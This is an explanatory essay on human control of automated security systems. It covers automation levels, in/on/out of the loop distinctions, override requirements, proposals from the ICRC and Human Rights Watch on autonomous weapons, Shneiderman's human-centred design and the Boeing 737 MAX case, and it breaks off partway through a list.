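# Human control of automated security systems and how it differs from excluding automation

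## Automation, control and override in security systems

Armed forces, intelligence services and cyber defenders use automated systems to watch for threats, recommend responses and, in some cases, carry them out. Automation here means a machine doing all or part of a task that a person did or could do. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that searches for incoming missiles and fires on them, first went aboard a ship in 1980, according to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

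Human control means people's ability to determine what a system does, by setting limits beforehand, intervening while it runs, or both. More automation sometimes reduces human control, and the main dispute in this field is whether it has to. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing fairly exactly what a person and a machine each do when they work together.

### One ship, four modes

In a hypothetical example, a warship is in a strait that airliners also cross. Its air-defence system has a radar that detects aircraft, software that classifies each one as friendly, unknown or hostile and recommends a response, and missiles that the system can launch. The radar detects an aircraft 40 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 250 metres a second. The aircraft does not answer the ship's identification query, a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically.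 The captain wants any missile to be launched before the aircraft comes within 15 kilometres, which leaves 100 seconds.

In manual mode, the system only displays the aircraft on a screen. The operator looks at its speed, height and course, judges whether it is hostile and, if so, chooses and launches a missile. If the operator does nothing, the ship launches no missile, even if the aircraft is hostile.

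In approval mode, the software classifies the aircraft as hostile, recommends a particular missile and launches it only if the operator presses a key.

Veto mode reverses the default. The system announces that it will launch in 20 seconds and does so unless the operator stops it. If the operator is looking at another screen or cannot decide, the effect is the same as if they had chosen to fire.

In fully automatic mode, the captain switches the system on and sets the conditions under which it may fire, such as a sector of sky, a minimum speed, and no reply to an identification query. From then on, the system fires a missile at any aircraft that meets these conditions, and nobody aboard the ship has a chance to intervene.

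Approval and veto modes can run on identical software, with the same operator at the same console. They differ only in what the system does if the operator doesn't respond. When a ship's defense system detects an aircraft, it holds fire by default in approval mode and fires by default in veto mode. A slow operator therefore endangers the ship's crew in approval mode if the aircraft is an attacker, and the passengers in veto mode if it is an airliner.

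Real systems have modes close to those of the invented ship. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the modes of Aegis and Patriot and finds them much alike. In the lowest mode, the user evaluates each radar track (an object that the radar is following) and assigns it an identity. In the second, the machine assigns the identity. In the third, the machine picks out the threatening targets and the user engages them. In the highest, either system fires by itself on threats that meet set parameters, but a person can halt the engagement. The name of Patriot's highest mode, "automatic engagement mode", can mislead, because a person's ability to stop it makes it closer to the invented ship's veto mode than to its fully automatic one.

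### Ten levels of automation

Engineers' standard scale for such arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people operate submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how much of that work a computer might take over. The scale's ten levels run from fully manual to fully automatic. The version below paraphrases computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's summary in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with the ship's equivalent beside each level.

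| Level | What the computer does | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Manual mode |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every possible response, from a radio warning to a missile |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | Suggests one missile, which the operator launches by hand |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval mode |
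| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto mode |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Fully automatic, with a report after every launch |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Fully automatic, with reports on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | Fully automatic, with reports when the software selects them |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Fully automatic, with no reports |

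From level 2 to level 4 the computer does more of the choosing, but the person still acts. At level 5 the computer carries out the action if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. No level describes a person halting an action that is already under way, which the top modes of Aegis and Patriot allow. Shneiderman also objects that a single line from manual to automatic rests on the assumption that more automation must mean less human control.

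Still, the scale corrects the common mistake of seeing automation as all or nothing, with either a person or a machine running the system. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer on air defence from the US Army Research Laboratory, reports Sheridan's complaint that laymen make this mistake. He observed that, in practice, automated systems rarely leave the operator with no functions.

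### Four stages

A single automation level for a whole system, such as "the ship is at level 5", is also too coarse because it does not show which part of the job is at that level. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function in a system to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

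In approval mode, the ship's radar acquires information and its software does all the analysis, without human help. The software and the operator share the choice, since the software proposes an action and the operator decides whether to approve it. Once the operator presses the key, the launch and the missile's flight are automatic. Three of the four stages are therefore almost wholly automated, even though no missile launches without a human decision.

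Weapons also automate some functions and leave others to people. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) points out that a precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself but does not choose its target. The SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea tested on its border with the North, uses sensors to find people automatically, but a soldier decides whether to fire. Human Rights Watch notes that it reportedly has an automatic mode as well. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see knows about the target only through sensors and processors, and computers steer the missile after launch. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) nevertheless regards the pilot as being in control, because the pilot decides to fire.

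That judgement can be challenged, because a machine that controls what the pilot sees may also determine much of what the pilot decides. But the four stages at least help identify where to look for that influence.

### In, on and out of the loop

Lawyers and diplomats seldom use the ten levels. They talk instead about a loop, the cycle in which a system senses something, decides what to do and acts. Human Rights Watch uses this idea to sort robotic weapons into three groups. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

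A person is in the loop if, between activation and effect, the system needs their approval to act. They are on the loop if the system acts unless they object, and out of the loop if neither approval nor objection would make a difference. On the invented ship, the operator is therefore in the loop in manual and approval modes, on the loop in veto mode, and out of the loop in fully automatic mode. Even in fully automatic mode, the captain had a say earlier, when choosing the firing conditions.

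The categories of human control are less distinct than their names suggest. C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx that the United States sent to Iraq in 2005, shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. According to one US Army publication, a human operator certifies each target, which would put the operator in the loop. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, says the operator really has only a veto, with half a second to use it. For reasons like this, Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" even with a human on the loop, if supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. By contrast, the US military's definition of an autonomous weapon system, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes any weapon that can select and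 engage targets without further operator input once activated, even if an operator can override it. By that definition, the ship in veto mode is both an autonomous weapon and under human supervision.

### What an override needs

An override is a human action that stops, reverses or replaces what a system is doing or is about to do. Suppose the aircraft in the strait is an airliner whose radio equipment has failed, the ship is in veto mode, and the countdown has begun. To stop the launch, the operator needs a signal that something is wrong, an understanding of what it means, time, the authority to act, and a mechanism that works. The mechanism, such as a red button, is the easiest of these to provide. If any of them is missing, only luck will prevent the launch.

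The countdown tells the operator that the system is about to fire, but it doesn't help the operator judge the signal, because it looks the same whether or not the target is a bomber. If everything on the screen comes from the same classification software, a wrong answer looks just like a right one, and any reason for doubt has to come from another source, such as a second radar, a voice on the radio or a timetable of civil flights. Automation can also remove evidence. Kahn and colleagues describe a function in Aegis that removes tracks from the user's display when they meet preset criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. This is probably useful on most days, but it also means that the user can't question the tracks it removes.

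Operators need to understand a situation as well as stay alert. Hawley and colleagues call this understanding situational awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, grasping what it means, and projecting what will happen next. They consider it necessary for effective intervention and think it comes from having a real part in the work, which an operator who mostly watches does not have. Operators also have to know what the machine does. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner carried software called MCAS, which adjusted the aircraft's flight automatically to prevent a stall. According to Shneiderman, its designers believed that it could not fail, so the user manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override, although the system had an override. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

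Needing permission to intervene reduces the time an operator has to do it. An operator who has 20 seconds and the authority to act alone may manage, but if the rules require the operator to reach the captain first, the call may take most of that time. Standing orders can also affect whether operators intervene. Kahn and colleagues report that US Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode for fighting with Patriot. Such an order need not forbid anyone to halt an engagement, but it puts the burden of explanation on the person who departs from the machine's plan.

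Monitoring a system is a safeguard only if the operator can also stop it. Germany's Mantis, a gun system for protecting bases from rockets and mortars, detects and engages targets in a process that the operator "only has to monitor", and Human Rights Watch could not establish from its sources whether monitoring included the power to override. Actions also differ in whether they can be corrected afterwards. If a cyber-defence program wrongly cuts a computer off from its network, a technician can usually repair the damage by reconnecting it. The operator on the ship can cancel a launch, and perhaps destroy a missile in flight, but cannot override anything after that.

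Whether an override works depends mostly on what happens long before anyone uses it. Horowitz and Scharre reach a similar conclusion by defining meaningful human control, a phrase campaigners and diplomats use for control that is real rather than nominal. Their definition has three components: the operator makes an informed and conscious decision about using the weapon; the operator has enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful; and the people responsible for the weapon have designed it, tested it and trained its operators so that control is effective. The third component requires work months or years before the weapon is first fired.

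### Two claims that often run together

The claim that human control requires keeping automation out is separate from the claim that automation means replacing the human decision, though the two sound alike. Someone who believes both will see every new automatic function as a loss of control. The ship is a problem for both claims.

Human control of a security system does not always require excluding automation. If a navy adds software that blocks any launch into a marked airliner corridor unless the captain unlocks it, the ship has more automation and the people in charge of it have more say over what it does. Leaving the final step to a person also does not guarantee control. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who presses the approval button by reflex exercises little if any judgement over the use of force.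 Kahn and colleagues cite a remark about the Patriot missile system that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in effect a fully automatic one.

Automation need not replace the operator, since three of the four stages can be automatic while a person still decides whether to fire. Even when a machine takes over a decision, people's work tends to change more than it disappears, a point Parasuraman and colleagues make about automation in general. On the ship, the operator in veto mode supervises a system that chooses targets instead of choosing them personally, which is a different job and may well be harder. A person also decides which mode to use. Sheridan, whom Hawley and colleagues follow here, speaks of "trading" control when a person hands a task over to the computer, as a Patriot operator does by switching from semi-automatic to automatic. How much control the operator keeps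 after the handover depends on whether they can tell when to take the task back.

Automation may still weaken human control. If a navy ran the ship in fully automatic mode with careless firing conditions, both claims would describe it fairly well. The example shows only that we can't settle by definition whether automation undermines control.

Human Rights Watch argues that some decisions, above all the decision to use lethal force against people, must be left to people however capable machines become. Shneiderman holds that automation and human control are separate dimensions, and that designers should usually try to increase both. Others would let machines make the decisions they make better than people, while people keep control by setting the machines' limits and checking their results.

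## The case for keeping some decisions away from machines

Human Rights Watch is one of several bodies that want to exclude machines from certain decisions. It helped to found Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 civil society groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that promotes the laws of war, shares much of their position. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called for new rules. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes their statement that machine targeting of people is "a moral line that we must not cross".

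Pope Leo XIV took a similar position in May 2026 in his first encyclical, a letter of formal church teaching. He wrote that the decision to use lethal force "cannot be delegated to opaque or ...". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) presents the letter as a continuation of the Church's long-held view.

Their case starts with how an autonomous weapon finds its target. The weapon carries a target profile, a description of the kind of thing to attack, and strikes whatever its sensors match to that description. The user does not point it at a particular person or vehicle. On the invented ship in fully automatic mode, the profile is the captain's set of firing conditions, and an airliner with a dead radio fits it as well as a bomber does. The captain has decided to use force, but not against that aircraft in particular, and nobody else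 has made that decision. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) argues that this means no person decides whom the force is used against.

### Dignity

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) sets out the argument from dignity in full. On this argument, every person has an inherent worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill that person. Respecting it requires whoever decides to kill to understand the value of a human life. A machine isn't alive and has no such understanding. It compares a person's weight, heat or sound with a profile, and so treats the person as a set of measurements, which campaigners call digital dehumanisation. Killing by profile therefore wrongs even an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot.

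The dignity argument applies even to machines that make no mistakes. Human Rights Watch, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, says its concern would remain even if autonomous weapons could "make no errors in outcomes", so better sensors would not resolve it. But if they turned out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, anyone who held the argument without exception would have to accept the additional deaths from using soldiers. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that people also violate human rights, "sometimes egregiously", but says people are at least capable of respecting others and of facing the consequences when they do not.

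The premise about understanding is the easiest to attack. A gunner who shells a map reference 20 kilometres away never sees the people there and may think of them only as coordinates. A defender of the argument can answer that the gunner could have thought about them and held fire, whereas nobody had that chance before the machine killed its victim. This difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter much to the soldiers being shelled.

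Dignity also does not explain why a target profile of a tank should be more acceptable than one of a person. Tanks have crews, and a weapon that targets tanks kills those crews just as anonymously. The laws of war provide a better reason for treating the two differently.

### Legal judgement

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Its proportionality rule also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula determines what is excessive. That depends on who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve at that moment.

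Suppose a commander launches a drone that will circle for six hours and attack any radar of a certain type. At launch, the only such radar stands in an empty field. Three hours later, its crew parks it beside a hospital. The radar is still a lawful target, but an attack on it may now be disproportionate. A pilot who arrived then could see the hospital and turn away. The commander had to judge the strike at launch, without knowing where or when it would happen.

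The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the law places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that they can't pass those duties to a machine. Since they don't know which strikes an autonomous weapon will make, they have to satisfy themselves before activating it that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout its area and for as long as it is active. They can do this only if very little can change in the meantime.

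A warship or a tank is, in legal terms, a military objective by nature, and it usually remains one between a weapon's activation and its strike. But a truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while the army is using it, and a weapon set to search for such trucks might detect an identical one full of fleeing civilians.

People's legal status can change faster still. The law forbids attacking a soldier who has surrendered or been disabled by wounds, and either can happen in seconds. In sensor data, a man putting down his rifle and raising his hands may look much like a man about to aim it. Countries also disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC adds that swarms of weapons unable to recognise surrender might leave no survivors,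 and the law forbids fighting on that basis.

Part of this argument is a forecast about technology. The ICRC holds that only humans can reliably judge such contexts, and Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that a machine will ever understand people as well as people do. Those claims are more likely to prove wrong as machines improve. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on how capable machines are. Even if a weapon classified people perfectly, the commander responsible for the attack would still have approved it without knowing whom it would kill.

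### Responsibility

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. If a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, they may be unable to predict or control it, and it would then be unfair to blame them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in 2007. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the programmer can say that the machine's choices went beyond the program, and the commander can say that nobody ordered that attack. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

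Human Rights Watch argues that a court would struggle to convict an operator for an unpredictable act by a system the operator could not understand, and that victims would face legal obstacles in suing the system's developers.

But someone did switch the weapon on, and the ICRC itself insists that a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for whether the attack is lawful. An officer who releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians risks their lives and can be held responsible for taking that risk. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports a similar view from the lawyer Leah West, that commanders who choose to depend on such systems could expose themselves to criminal liability.

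That leaves a smaller gap, in cases where the officer took reasonable care and the machine did something nobody could have foreseen. The gap is a good reason to ban weapons whose behaviour people can't predict, but a much weaker reason to ban predictable ones.

### A ban or a degree of control

In 2013 Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, credits the phrase to Article 36's director, Richard Moyes, who later refined the idea with the researcher Heather Roff. Moyes and Roff called for predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, the chance for timely human action, and accountability mechanisms.

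Every item on that list can be met to different degrees, and philosophers have since proposed competing theories of the standard as a whole. A government that needs faster weapons could keep the phrase and gradually relax its meaning. Campaigners still want the standard, which Human Rights Watch would make a general duty in a treaty, but they also want firm prohibitions. Roff has come to doubt part of the programme, because she worries that insisting on physical control makes older weapons look preferable when a human pushes the button, even where they do more harm.

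Landmines are the main precedent for a prohibition. The ICRC regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a mine detects a person or vehicle and explodes without further human action. States first tried restricting mines in 1980, then strengthened the restrictions in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could remain active. Most states still found this insufficient for mines that people set off, and in 1997 they agreed to ban those entirely. Mines meant for vehicles stayed legal. The number of mine victims has since fallen greatly.

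The ICRC acknowledges that anti-personnel mines have not disappeared, partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their adversaries do. It considers bans most successful when they come before a weapon reaches the battlefield, as with blinding lasers. It may already be too late for that with autonomous weapons, because Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that armed forces are deploying them, including in Ukraine. Compliance would also be harder to check than with mines, because an inspector can recognise an anti-personnel mine by examining it, but a drone built to attack tanks might attack soldiers after a software change.

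### What the ICRC would prohibit and restrict

The ICRC has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. That year its president, Peter Maurer, gave both ethical and legal grounds for the proposed ban on targeting people. The ICRC's aim, according to its 2026 advocacy paper, is "not to ban all autonomous weapons" (ICRC, 2026). The position paper divides them as follows.

| System | What the ICRC proposes |
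|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons whose workings and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain | Prohibit |
| Autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly | Prohibit |
| All other autonomous weapons | Restrict to targets that are military objectives by nature and to situations without civilians or civilian objects; limit the duration, area and number of strikes; require supervision and a means of timely intervention and deactivation as far as feasible, and otherwise a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism |
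| Weapons that automate only other functions, such as navigation or locking on to a target already chosen | Outside the definition of an autonomous weapon |

The ban on unpredictable systems would probably cover many weapons that use machine learning, especially those that keep learning after activation, and some swarms. It is less clear-cut than the ban on targeting people, because somebody has to decide how well a system must be understood.

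The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) puts the proposals into treaty language. It responds to a draft from the UN expert group on these weapons. The group adopted its final report on 4 September, ahead of a conference in November, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The draft already prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC asked states to keep that paragraph and proposed two additions.

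One proposed rule would prohibit developing or using any automated weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording closely follows the landmine ban. The proposed rule covers weapons "designed or used" this way, so an army could not avoid the ban by using an anti-tank weapon against infantry.

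The other would restrict use to military objectives by nature, a limit that appeared in earlier drafts. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes.

The ICRC called both additions indispensable to any eventual treaty, yet it also called the draft without them a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations. It was evidently willing to begin without the ban and argue for it during the talks. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law blog on 3 December, still argued for the ban.

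These rules would allow South Korea's border sentry gun, the SGR-A1, if a soldier decided each shot, but would prohibit the automatic mode it reportedly has. The hypothetical ship could keep its radar, classification software and self-guiding missiles. While airliners were crossing the strait, however, it could not use veto or fully automatic mode against aircraft, because both modes would select and attack targets without further human action where civilian aircraft are present. It could still use approval mode, in which most of the work is automated.

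### Weapons that already fire automatically

Few people think it immoral for the Phalanx to shoot down a missile by itself. Critics ask why automatic fire is wrong elsewhere if it is acceptable there.

In a paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2016) defined autonomous weapons broadly enough to include some existing ones, so that states could examine what made those acceptable. In its position paper, the ICRC answers that armed forces typically use these existing weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Human Rights Watch likewise describes the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket interceptor as limited in their targets, area and period of operation.

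This is a good reply, but making it means accepting that the objection refutes the view that a machine must never fire on its own. Defenders of a ban have to say instead that whether this is wrong depends on what the machine fires at and where.

A rocket interceptor protecting a city is a harder case for limits on autonomous weapons. The incoming rocket is plainly military and has nobody aboard, but the city is full of civilians, and the ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. Taken literally, that would forbid automatic interception where people most need it. Negotiators could write an exception for defence against unmanned projectiles, or they could require a person to approve each launch and accept the delay.

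### Decisions before the final one

A more damaging objection is that the proposed line comes too late in the process. Suppose software searches phone records and camera footage, identifies a man as a probable fighter and recommends an attack, and an officer approves it after a few seconds. Because a human selected the target, the weapon is not autonomous and no ban applies. But a machine has reduced the man to data, and the officer may know almost nothing else about him.

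Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that this earlier selection raises ethical problems, as well as the killing itself. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army project meant to let vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. It gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, and the operator decides whether to fire. Schwarz argues that such systems narrow what the operator can consider, and that the human becomes one component of the system while officially controlling it. If she is right, the arguments for keeping machines out of the final decision also apply to much of what comes before it, including the warnings and options that a leader would receive when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

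The ICRC's position paper does not cover decision-support systems, which supply information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Human Rights Watch has broadened its own position. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), it calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states have agreed safeguards, including a guarantee that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". It also argues that an army that chooses a faster way of attacking cannot use lack of time as an excuse for failing to check its targets.

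The moratorium addresses the objection, but only by giving up a clear boundary. An officer who approves a machine's list without reading it is using AI as the basis for the decision, but an analyst who has software translate an intercepted call and then spends a day checking the translation against other evidence probably is not. Most military uses of AI fall between these two, so to enforce the moratorium, states would have to decide how much reliance is too much.

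## The case for raising automation and human control together

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC ask which decisions a machine may make. Engineers who design cockpits, cars and medical devices usually assume instead that machines will do much of the work, and they look for designs that let people see what is happening and change it. Ben Shneiderman has turned this practice into a general theory that a designer can often give a machine more to do and its user more control at the same time.

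Shneiderman did not always think that automation and human control could increase together. In the first edition of his textbook, in 1986, he wrote of "balancing" the two, as if more of one meant less of the other. By the sixth edition, in 2016, the aim was to ensure human control while increasing automation. Shneiderman (2021) compares the two editions in *Designing for Increased Autonomy & Human Control*.

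### Two axes instead of one

Shneiderman plots automation on one axis and human control on the other, so a device can be high or low on each. He gives examples of all four combinations.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Lift, phone camera |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, landmine | Airbag, pacemaker, defensive weapon |

The phone camera best illustrates what he means. It sets the focus and exposure, which photographers once did themselves, and compensates for shaking hands. But the user can preview the picture on the screen and tap the part that should be sharp. The camera does more of the work than an old manual one did, and most users get closer to the picture they wanted.

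Shneiderman aims for high automation and high human control in complex tasks that designers understand poorly and that people carry out in changing conditions. He does not want every device to combine the two as the camera does. People ride bicycles and play pianos partly for the pleasure of mastering them, and an airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide anything. He also accepts low human control for predictable tasks, such as changing gear in a car.

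Shneiderman's example of pain relief after surgery covers all four combinations of low and high automation and control. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump could vary the dose using body sensors, but these do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for each dose, with a lockout of six to ten minutes to prevent an overdose. In the design he prefers, the patient still squeezes the trigger, while software works out a suitable dose and explains any limit, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre.

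He marks excessive automation and excessive human control as danger regions at the edges of the chart. He puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the first. In the second, people can make deadly mistakes that a machine could easily have prevented, and the usual remedy is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action until some condition holds. On a jet airliner, for instance, pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. This interlock removes an option that the pilots would almost never want.

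The ten-level scale cannot describe the camera, because each step up the scale reduces the person's control. Shneiderman complains that the scale has nevertheless shaped decades of design, including the car industry's six levels of self-driving. He quotes Sheridan, one of its inventors, as saying in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

The criticism is fair for whole tasks but less fair for single decisions. If the software chooses which missile to fire, the operator has lost that choice. Shneiderman would have to reply that the operator gains something more important elsewhere, and whether that is true depends on the system.

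### Billings and the airline cockpit

The idea is older than the chart. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a guide written for NASA, Billings (1991) tried to explain why automation seemed to prevent some air accidents and cause others. Since 1975, airliners had carried a device that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground but leaves them to make the aircraft climb, and crashes of that kind had fallen sharply. Yet in two other accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently failed to check before take-off that they had set up the aircraft correctly, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them did not work. Billings suspected that crews had come to rely on the warning, which was meant only as a backup.

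He started from the premise that the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight and so must be in command. To command, the pilot must be involved in the operation, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed about it. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, which has to be predictable, because people recognise a fault by noticing that a machine is behaving unusually. Since pilots make mistakes too, the automation should also monitor them. The pilot needs to know what the automation is set to do, and the automation needs information about what the pilot intends to do.

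Billings used a single scale on which the pilot's involvement falls as the machine takes over, whereas Shneiderman has separate axes for automation and human control. Billings also held that a fully autonomous system is not human-centred "by definition". But the ground-proximity warning he discusses would belong with the phone camera in Shneiderman's high-automation, high-control corner, because it adds automation and gives pilots more control over where the aircraft goes.

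### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX feel to pilots like the previous generation of 737, according to Fortune (2020). The software relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If the angle seemed too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

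*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what happened when that sensor failed. The day before the first crash, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia found the nose of their aircraft repeatedly pushing down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric power. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

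The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. Less than five months later, the same kind of fault set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people.

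Both Lion Air crews had the cutout switches, but only the first had someone who understood the problem. The second crew didn't even have a note about it in the log. The House committee found that Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and rejected the idea of an indicator light for it.

Boeing relied on pilots to correct any malfunction. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that the company assumed they would respond in about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in 2012. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that such assumptions did not match the experience of the crews, who faced several alarms at once. In a passage quoted by Aerospace America, it added that this combination of alarms did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately.

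In Billings's terms, the pilots were in command, but Boeing had not informed them about the system, so they could not monitor it or predict what it would do. Billings had published his principles more than 25 years before the MAX entered service.

Boeing's repair is better evidence for Shneiderman's case than the crashes are, because the repaired aircraft checks more things automatically than the original did and gives its pilots more control. Boeing kept MCAS, but the new software compares both sensors to detect a faulty one, according to a review by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that the Senate Commerce Committee quotes. MCAS now activates only once, and weakly enough for pilots to counter it by pulling back on the control column, according to AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX*. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading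 Room* also lists an alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree.

This makes "excessive automation" a poor description of the original fault. Boeing had automated the wrong thing, with too little checking, and hidden it from the people who were supposed to correct it.

### Turning the principle into a method

Designers who want to raise both automation and human control need a procedure for doing so. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) offers one for military systems. It defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as life, safety or privacy. Under this procedure, people must make every moral decision, though a machine may carry it out.

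The designers first analyse the technology, including what it senses, which goals it pursues and whether it learns. They then find out who makes which decisions in the field, with what information and under what time pressure, and write scenarios of both success and failure. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians review these scenarios and mark where values conflict. For example, a robot that searches a house for terrorists may protect the neighbourhood but intrude on the residents' privacy.

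Next, the designers decide how to handle each of these points. They can bar the machine from some settings. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire at missiles by itself, is used in automatic mode only in open water, where falling debris does less harm. They can also divide the work between the machine and a person. A drone might survey an area alone until its operator notices civilians and takes over, or it might detect a sensitive situation itself and pass the decision to a person. Finally, they could give the machine its own moral model, but van Diggelen and colleagues consider the technology for this immature.

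The last step is to test the design in a laboratory and revise it. The designers did this with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had wrecked a block of flats. Each simulated team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several soldiers thought human control was important but did not want to have to approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The designers therefore added requirements to limit the communication load and to show each robot's location and activity.

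An early simulation with eight people cannot show that the method produces safer systems. But their complaints suggest that exercising control takes attention, and that if designers add approval requests, soldiers may have too little attention left for the important ones.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to an inspection list, describing four properties that a system needs. On the hypothetical ship, they would apply roughly as follows.

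1. **A moral operating domain.** The navy specifies where the system should operate as well as where it can, and keeps it within those bounds. The missiles may be able to hit anything within range, but the navy might rule out automatic fire near an airliner route.
2. **Compatible pictures of the situation.** The operator and the software need matching representations of the task and of each other's limits. If the operator believes that the ship is in approval mode while the software is in veto mode, each is leaving the decision to the other.
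3. **Ability and authority.** The people responsible must be able to intervene, and have permission to.
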